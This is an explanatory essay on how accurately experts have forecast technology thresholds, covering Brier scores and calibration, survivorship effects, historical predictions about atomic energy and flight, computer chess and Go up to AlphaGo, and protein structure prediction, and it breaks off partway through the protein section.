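# How well experts have forecast technology thresholds, from Go to quantum computers, and what that means for dangerous AI capabilities

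## What a threshold forecast is and how to judge one

A threshold forecast is a prediction of when a technology will cross a definite line, such as a program beating the best human Go player or a quantum computer breaking a standard encryption key. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide how early to prepare for a technology, and such technologies now include AI systems that could do serious harm. Enough written forecasts have come due that some can be compared with what happened.

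One of them dates from the autumn of 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Each researcher considered four of them, so each task drew about 250 answers. The task they expected AI to manage last was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, by around 2050.

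In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

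So the researchers were wrong by more than two decades. How badly that reflects on them depends on exactly what the survey asked and how much probability they had assigned to an early date.

### The event and the question

A threshold event either happens or doesn't by a given date, and a resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding which. "AI solves a Millennium Prize problem" needs such a rule because a forecaster could mean several things by it, as the Riemann proof shows. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises the account of Alpöge, who says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof counts as a crossing if the criterion requires a checked proof found with an AI's help, but probably not if it requires an AI working alone. If the criterion is tied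 to the prize money, the forecast can't be resolved until the Clay Institute decides.

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to count a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. This rule separates feasibility from commercial decisions, but it makes the answers hard to score. A demonstration would prove a task feasible, but nothing can prove it infeasible, because if no laboratory has done it by 2030, perhaps none could, or perhaps none tried.

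Researchers can ask about a threshold event by giving a date and asking for a probability ("how likely is it within ten years?"), which is a fixed-year question, or by giving a probability and asking for a date ("by what year is there an even chance?"), which is a fixed-probability question. Grace and colleagues put one form to half of their respondents and the other to the rest, and the fixed-year form produced later dates. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The "27 years" is where the average curve reaches 50%.

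A 50% chance by 2050 is spread over many years, including the early ones, so it is not a prediction that the event will happen in 2050. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the chance is the same every year. If it adds up to 50% over 27 years, the chance of a crossing within the first three is 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%. The survey's actual curve may have a different shape. But on this assumption, someone who held that view made a poor forecast without treating what then happened as impossible.

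### Calibration and the Brier score

A single event cannot show whether 7% was a reasonable forecast. Judging that requires many forecasts, and the usual test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from the outcomes. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is the average of (p − y)² over all the questions. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

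Take two invented forecasters, Ines and Karl, and four invented events that might happen by the end of some year.

| Event | Happened? | Ines | Squared error | Karl | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cargo drone crosses the Atlantic | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A robot assembles a wardrobe unaided | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A fusion plant sells electricity | No | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
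| A battery airliner carries passengers | No | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.25 | | 0.05 |

Karl's errors add up to 0.20, so his score is a quarter of that, 0.05. Squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. If the battery airliner had flown, Karl's 10% forecast would have given him an error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that line. His total would have risen to 1.00 and his score to 0.25, the same score as Ines, who knew nothing.

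It also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p, so an honest report gives the lowest (best) expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Ines is perfectly calibrated, because she said 50% four times and half of the events occurred. But her forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. *Calibeating* (2022) describes a similar pair of weather forecasters, who both have a perfect calibration score but whose Brier scores are 0 and 1/4. It also describes Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, which means that good calibration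 alone doesn't prove knowledge.

What Ines lacks has a name, resolution (no relation to the resolution criterion). It measures how far the events that a forecaster rates as likely really do happen more often than the others. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the calibration error, so a low value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of them that happen. In the example b is one half, so uncertainty is 0.25. Ines has reliability 0 and resolution 0, which leaves a score of 0.25. Karl has reliability 0.05 and resolution 0.25, which leaves a score of 0.05. Four questions are too few to measure calibration. Karl comes out worse calibrated than Ines only because he used each probability once, and the frequency for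 a single event can only be 0% or 100%.

The uncertainty term is also the score of someone who gives every event the same probability b, the base rate, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. If only one in ten technology thresholds on a list is reached, a person who answers 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks much better than Ines's 0.25 but reflects no more insight into any particular threshold. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable unless one knows how often the answer was yes.

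### Forecasts that are still open

Errors in long forecasts come to light sooner when the predicted date is too late than when it is too early. If an expert says 2050 and the event comes in 2026, the error is plain in 2026. If the event won't come until 2090, nobody can know that the forecast was too early until 2050.

The effect can be large. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives each of ten milestones an even chance of being crossed within 27 years, with the constant yearly chance assumed above, the expert should expect 0.74 crossings in the first three years, or about one. If one milestone is crossed at the three-year mark, an observer who looks only at settled cases sees a single forecast that was 24 years too late and no errors in the other direction. The observer wrongly concludes that the expert is far too cautious.

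The remedy is to grade all ten at the same date, using the probability that the forecaster gave to a crossing by then. The crossed milestone contributes an error of about 0.86 and the nine others about 0.005 each. The average is 0.091, almost the same as the 0.09 that a person would score by knowing in advance that one in ten would be crossed and giving each a 10% chance. This works only if the forecaster gave a whole probability curve or answered a fixed-year question for the right year, so a forecast that gives only a date, such as "2050", can't be graded this way.

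Most of the forecasts on record can't be judged yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch falls due in 2030. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. Promises with short deadlines can be judged sooner. If a company leader announces a product for next year, a failure to deliver it will be clear by the end of that year. A collection of short promises can therefore make forecasters look too hopeful, while long forecasts can make them look too cautious.

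### Milestones that move together

A survey with thirty AI milestones provides fewer than thirty independent tests of its respondents, because one advance can let AI reach many milestones at once. Ashish K. (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, describes the shock among mathematicians when AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems within two months. Anyone who had expected both solutions in the 2050s got both dates wrong because of a single mistake about how good AI would become at mathematics.

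If every pair among n results has correlation r, an average over them is about as informative as an average over n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. Thirty milestones are then about as informative as four or five independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and as two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI milestones, but errors do seem to cluster by field. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated AI progress on all four main measures and overestimated progress in both green hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who scores well on twenty AI questions may simply have held the right general view of AI in those years.

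### The cases people remember

The best-known threshold forecasts are remarks by famous people who turned out to be wrong, rather than results from surveys or tournaments. People remember them because the outcome was a surprise.

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to *The Times*. Soon afterwards (the next morning, in the usual account), the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

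Reports differ on what Rutherford forecast, if anything. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cabled report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, quotes him as saying that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that covers only "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. That version gives no date, and it was true. Rutherford's colleagues had a machine that fired protons at lithium, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was also irritated by newspaper stories of boundless power.

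He may not have been candid either. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a weapon. The history by Badash and colleagues offers some support, since it reports that in 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But it also quotes a letter in which he told an old friend not to worry, since atomic disintegration, if feasible, "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The letter reads like real doubt, but it seems to date from about 1920, well before the discovery of the neutron in 1932 changed the prospects, so it does not settle what he believed in 1933.

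The story about Wilbur Wright has even weaker support, since its source is Wright himself. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. As quoted in TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he added that he had "avoided all predictions" ever since.

Both stories have been influential in arguments about AI. The philosopher Toby Ord uses them in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, to argue that nobody should risk lives on an eminent scientist's confident denial. Yudkowsky (2017) goes further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that important developments very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who will bring them about. He grants that some who said "decades" were right,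 but argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether a development is fifty years away or two years away.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with much of this but objects to the evidence. Wright's remark comes from his own recollection seven years later, and it could be an embellishment, or a moment of frustration that he never meant as an estimate. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to release atomic energy, so the forecast helped bring about its own failure. A third commonly cited case is also weaker than it looks. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 he had produced one. But when somebody asked him what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, so his later success doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

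Aird's main complaint is about how Ord and Yudkowsky selected their cases. They had a point to make and knew of cases that fitted it. Someone looking for expert blunders will find four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding four is almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

Some of the replies in the comments below Aird's post are good. Technology is less predictable if dismissing a discovery can provoke someone to make it. A listener who takes "remote" to mean "never" is misled even if the speaker privately meant ten percent. Hand-picked cases can also set a minimum for how often important technologies surprise people. If history contains about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear energy, and those two surprised nearly everybody, then at least 2% did. That minimum may be enough for Ord, who wants to stop people from treating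 a denial as a guarantee, but it cannot support Yudkowsky's claim that such surprises happen "very often".

The forecasts that people retell leave out many others by Rutherford's contemporaries. The chemist Frederick Soddy was warning of atomic explosives in 1903. Francis Aston, who supplied the precise atomic weights behind much of the discussion, told the British Association in 1922 that the release of atomic energy might become the greatest achievement of the human race. Others erred on the hopeful side. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles. Measuring how often experts are right requires lists of questions written down beforehand, with every answer graded, including the dull ones.

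### Who makes the forecasts

Such lists mostly come from surveys and tournaments, and they let us compare different kinds of forecaster. Domain experts know the technology professionally but may not be good at predicting when it will arrive. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Company leaders know about unpublished work, which should help if Yudkowsky is right that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the most advanced project rather than on what the average researcher knows. They also need to please investors and have some power to make their own forecasts come true.

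Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some superforecasters and some domain experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups. The institute also collected answers from educated members of the public. Any group's forecasts can be combined into a single aggregate forecast, usually by taking the median.

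Simple rules serve as a check on all of them. The "no change" rule assumes that a measured quantity will stay where it is, which means a forecast of 0% for a threshold that nobody has crossed. Trend extrapolation continues the past rate of change until the quantity reaches the threshold, so it can't be used where there is nothing to measure, as with an unproved theorem. These rules take almost no effort to apply, so a group of experts who cannot beat them has added little. "No change" scores well on any list where few of the events happen, but on the 2023 mathematics question it would have earned a 1, the worst possible score.

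## Chess and Go: when would a program beat the best human?

Chess and Go are a good place to start because a match ends on a known date with an undisputed score, and people recorded forecasts decades before a program beat a champion at either game. Experts' forecasts for chess were fairly close once they had a long record of program ratings. In Go, most people who named a date predicted one that was too late, by anywhere from a year to most of a century.

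### Forty years of chess forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage from the talk, which Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. They had thin evidence for the forecast, since one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others could manage the rudiments of chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon could still claim that his proviso applied, because the international chess federation did not let programs compete for its titles.

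Other AI pioneers were nearly as hopeful. At a conference party in Edinburgh in August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy at chess. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Beating Levy was much easier than beating the world champion, but no program managed it in time. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 against the program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

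By then he had made his own forecast. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book" (quoted on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap). He was wrong about the electronic champion but right about the ten years. No program beat him in a match until 1989, when he lost to Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

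Forecasters in the 1980s had a measured trend, which Simon had lacked. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent should take 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in their games, or about three-quarters for a gap of 200. Programs had played enough people to have ratings too. In 1986 Levy took the ratings of the best programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend. It reached the world champion's level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did.

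The line was fairly straight because the programs all improved in much the same way. A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the resulting positions by counting the pieces and evaluating their placement. A faster computer can look further ahead. In a 1993 internet discussion, Richard Title estimated that looking one more move ahead added about 200 rating points and required a computer slightly more than four times as fast. Since computers got faster at a steady rate, ratings rose steadily too.

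The same discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), includes the results of a poll taken at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. It asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. The average among those who named a year was 2005, which was eight years too late, and the median was about 2000, three years too late. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the main designer of Deep Thought and later of Deep Blue, said 1994. David Cahlander said never, which a median can count as the latest answer but an average has to leave out. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the date on his own graph.

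Other opinions varied more. A panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a program would ever beat the top human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Scientific American (1990) recounts that in January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat any grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. *Chess and Computers* quotes a 1989 interview in which Kasparov was asked about a computer world champion and answered, "Ridiculous!" However, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted in COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) that a computer would be world champion within four years.

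Robert Hyatt's forecast got worse as the event came closer. Hyatt, who co-wrote the strong program Cray Blitz, said 2000 in the Edmonton poll, but by March 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years trying to work out how a program could tell whether an isolated passed pawn (an advanced pawn with no neighbours to defend it) was a strength or a weakness. He could usually tell, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find the answer. He conceded that Deep Blue's tactics might be nearly overwhelming if it could really search 14 single moves ahead, but he doubted that it would. His daily work had shown him exactly what programs did badly, but Deep Blue won four years later because it was very good at tactics.

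Some contributors asked whether "defeat" meant winning one game or a whole match, and the distinction made a large difference to the answers. Don Wedding forecast 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a game in February 1996 and in a match in May 1997, so Wedding had the right year for the game but was 23 years late for the match. Paul Rubin thought the match would never happen, because no champion would agree to play once machines had started winning.

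### Why Go looked safe

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious" (quoted in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*).

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Go was harder for computers than chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 200. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look as far ahead as a chess program did in a single turn. Even then, it would have no good way to score the positions it reached, because all Go stones are alike and a group's survival can depend on one stone. David Fotland, who wrote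 one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game.

The article also contains the best-known forecast about Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and added that it might take even longer. He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person who took up Go could beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it didn't show how fast they would improve.

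Three weeks later, players of an online betting game, the Foresight Exchange, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. That implies an even-chance date before 2020, so their central estimate was at most four years late, although Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, took the odds to mean that they did not expect a champion soon. Few Go forecasts gave a probability, and this one has a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

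That year Darren Cook, a programmer, also surveyed Go programmers and others on when a program would reach 1-dan, the first of the ranks for strong amateurs. John Tromp, a researcher who was about that strong, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet, beating the program Many Faces of Go by four games to none in December 2010. In January 2012 he lost to the program Zen by three games to one, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports.

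Tromp's margin was even smaller than those dates suggest. According to computer-go.info, Zen was already rated highly enough on an online Go server in 2010 to be expected to beat him, but its author had said it would not take part. So the optimists in Cook's survey may have been right about when a 1-dan program would exist, even though Cook lost the bet.

### Random games and a rising trend

Go programs improved quickly after 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an algorithm that let programs avoid judging positions directly. In this method, Monte Carlo tree search, the program follows a promising line of moves from the current position, then makes random moves for both sides until the game ends. It uses the result to update the winning rate of every position along the line, adds one new position to its tree, and repeats the process a huge number of times. If random games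 after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better.

The program plays more of these games from promising moves but also plays some from moves it has hardly tried. When its time runs out, it usually picks the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher winning rate, because, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains, 65,000 wins out of 100,000 is better evidence than 7 out of 10. Older Go programs had gained little from faster computers, but Monte Carlo programs gained a lot because a faster machine could play out more games.

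The weaker player in Go can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap between the two players. In 1998 very strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win, according to *Computer Go*. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a high-ranking professional with nine extra stones. By 2012 the program Zen had won with four extra stones against one of the world's best players. Zen's rank on an online Go server rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012.

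The early part of this trend is unreliable. Computer-go.info puts the best programs of 1997 only one rank below 1-dan, which hardly fits with handicaps of 25 stones. Strong players who had studied a program's weaknesses could beat it by far more than its rank implied, and Fotland warned that ratings from before programs played online were poor, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes. Progress also slowed after 2012. As of IEEE Spectrum's 2014 article, programs' best result against a top professional still required a four-stone handicap.

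Forecasters could get very different dates depending on which part of the trend they used. Hearn's 2008 *How long until a computer beats a pro* used computing power alone. MoGo's programmers had told Hearn that doubling the computation gave a 63% winning rate against the old version, which is worth about half a stone. A whole stone therefore needed four times the computation, or about four years of hardware progress. The professional MoGo had beaten thought he would have a hard game at eight stones, and at four years per stone, that made 32 years. Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable". He thought better algorithms might take a decade off that.

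Hiroshi Yamashita instead extrapolated from the programs' playing strength, which reflected better algorithms as well as better hardware. In 2011 he projected that programs would overtake the best human in four years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year. He thought that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, which implies that the champion was about ten ranks above the best program. But ranks are much closer together among professionals than among amateurs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *June 2012: 0/33 Turing Award winners predict computers* later calculated that the gap in 2012 was under five stones, which would have put the date at about 2017.

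The post describes a show of hands at a conference for Alan Turing's centenary, which 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. Before the vote, the computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson recalled an event around 1980 where everyone but him had predicted too early a date for a program to beat the best human at chess. He had predicted 2011, which was 14 years too late. The moderator then asked when a program would beat the best human at Go, counting down in steps of ten years, and only one man chose less than ten years. The vote is poor evidence because some people seem to have understood "ten years" as "within ten years" and others as "about ten years from now".

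Specialists were divided too. Several Monte Carlo programmers had expected their method to reach a limit, and Ingo (2012), in *Provocative Question*, had believed them until Zen kept improving. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a machine might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. Hsu had given a similar timescale in 2007. Jonathan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, now found it plausible that a program would beat the top players soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

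### AlphaGo

Neural networks brought the next burst of progress. In December 2014, researchers at Google and its AI company DeepMind described a network that chose moves directly from the board position. The network matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with tree search. A policy network suggested which moves were worth considering, and a value network estimated who was winning, so the program no longer had to rely on random games alone. It first learned from a large collection of human games and then from playing against itself. (It needed far more games than any person could play, which is why a 2016 survey of AI researchers asked separately about learning Go from a human number of games.)

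In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan told Scientific American that he had expected to win. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that the win came about ten years earlier than AI researchers had expected.

AlphaGo also won all but one of 500 games against other programs, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 points, though the gap to the strongest rival was probably smaller because some opponents were weak. Handicap games give a second measure of the gap. In March 2016, about a week after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Zen beat the veteran professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap, as computer-go.info records. The best of the other programs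 had therefore gained about one stone in four years, and AlphaGo was at least three stones ahead of them. A three-stone lead was worth a little over two years of progress at the pace of 2009 to 2012, when Zen rose four ranks in three years, but more than ten years at the later pace. These figures are rough because they come from single games against different opponents, but they suggest that Coulom's forecast of ten years was a sensible reading of the trend he could see in 2014.

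The match with Lee, the top player of the previous decade, began on March 9, 2016. People could study AlphaGo's October games beforehand. Google Research's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying, "I am confident that I can win," and the published ratings supported him. His rating was about 3,500. If the October version of AlphaGo was at about 3,100, under the Elo formula it would be expected to score only 9% of the points against him.

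But the program had five more months to improve. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, posted the day before the match, Brundage (2016) gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. DeepMind had published how AlphaGo's rating rose with added hardware at two seconds a move. Brundage extended that trend to about five minutes a move, closer to match conditions, and got roughly Lee's rating without counting any improvement in the program itself. He also took the apparent confidence of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as evidence, since Hassabis could see how the current version did against the October one. AlphaGo won four games to one.

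The table compares the Go forecasts that imply a date with that match.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About 2017 | 1 year late |
| Bob Hearn, from computing power | 2008 | 2040 | 24 years late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, from playing strength | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years late |
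| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | None |

A stricter test, beating the top-ranked player, would move the date to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Hsu's forecast would then have the right year, and Yamashita's would be off by two years.

Most of the chess and Go forecasts are single remarks without probabilities, so we can tell which way the forecasters erred and by how much, but not how well calibrated they were. Someone who answers "maybe ten years" could think the chance of success within two years is 5% or 25%. The forecasts also aren't a fair sample of expert opinion. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey about Go, and he complained that claims that the result was a great surprise were based on cherry-picked opinions.

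### A new method or more computers?

One explanation for the late forecasts is that forecasters can't predict a new invention by extrapolating from past progress. Go programs improved quickly after each of two inventions, tree search in 2006 and deep networks in 2014 and 2015. Hearn's estimate, which assumed that the method would not change, was 24 years too late. Brundage points out that AlphaGo's networks outperformed every earlier program even without tree search.

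The networks were public knowledge, though. One or two researchers at Facebook used them to raise their program by two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016, reportedly because it used them too. Anyone who followed the field in 2015 could see that progress had picked up again.

The other explanation is that DeepMind put far more resources into Go than anyone before it. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and the Facebook program had 64 graphics processors at most. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and adding hardware raised it from amateur to professional strength.

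Hearn's rule of thumb, one stone for every fourfold increase in processors, probably overstates how much the same hardware would have helped the old method. By that rule, going from 36 processors to 1,920, a factor of 53, would have been worth almost three stones, so a program that needed four stones against a professional would have needed about one. Hearn himself warned that MoGo's programmers had measured the gain against a weaker copy of the same program, and MoGo had needed nine stones in 2008 even with its 800-node supercomputer. More hardware seems to have helped AlphaGo so much because its networks could make good use of it.

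The size of the effort may have been the hardest part to forecast, because it depended on a company's decision. The trend up to 2014 came from small teams, and extending it meant assuming that small teams would keep doing the work. But Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled that at a meeting about a year before the match, experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had waited another ten or twenty years, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one leap.

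## Protein structure prediction: a threshold few people had dated

Four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Scientists had been working towards this threshold for half a century and had tracked their progress in public since 1994, but few seem to have written down when they expected to reach it.

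### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what the protein does depends largely on that shape. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) recounts a 1961 experiment by Christian Anfinsen, which showed that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, with some exceptions. In principle, a computer could work out the shape from the sequence and save a laboratory a slow and expensive measurement. But it can't try every possible shape, because even for a small piece of protein that would take longer than the age of the universe, according to *AI revolutions in biology* (2021).

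Every two years, researchers test their methods for predicting protein structures in a competition, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public. They send out the amino-acid sequences, and competitors usually have three weeks to return predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. The organisers describe this process in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

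The main score, the global distance test or GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.) The score is the average of the four percentages (*Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*). If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores about 84.

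A random guess scores around 20, and a prediction with the right overall fold scores 50 or more. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment. Even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100, because laboratory measurements contain errors. In earlier rounds, the best predictions for the easiest proteins levelled off at around 90.

The hardest proteins to predict are those that don't resemble any protein with a known structure. The table shows roughly how the best scores on them changed.

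| Round | Best score on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no improvement |
| 2014 | Slightly higher |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | About 58 |
| 2020 | About 85 |

The figures for 2016 and 2018 are the winning team's average and come from a personal blog post, automatic-ally's *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018). The 2020 figure comes from the organisers' trend line through the best entry for each protein, which gives slightly higher scores. On that measure, the 2018 score was a little above 60. AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 across easy and hard proteins together.

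The improvement after 2014 came from using evolution as evidence. Species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare many versions of a protein and infer that pairs which change together are close to each other. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the contacts that programs predicted most confidently were right. The figure rose to nearly 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018, when teams used deep neural networks.

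DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which won in 2018, predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be and then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold2's neural network produced the three-dimensional coordinates directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system on the accuracy of the final shape.

The contact scores in 2016 were a sign that predicted structures might soon improve. Forecasters could not have used the same scores to anticipate the 2020 advance, because contact accuracy did not rise in that round.

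### What people wrote beforehand

In June 2007, the biophysicist Ken Dill, with Ozkan and other colleagues, published a review called *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?*, but they gave no date. They argued that the central problems of principle, "and even key problems of implementation and practice, have already been solved". For small, simple proteins, they reported, public web servers could often predict the structure to within 2 to 6 ångströms. According to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*, the journal *Science* ran an article on the subject the following year, with comments from Dill, under the headline "Problem Solved* (*sort of)".

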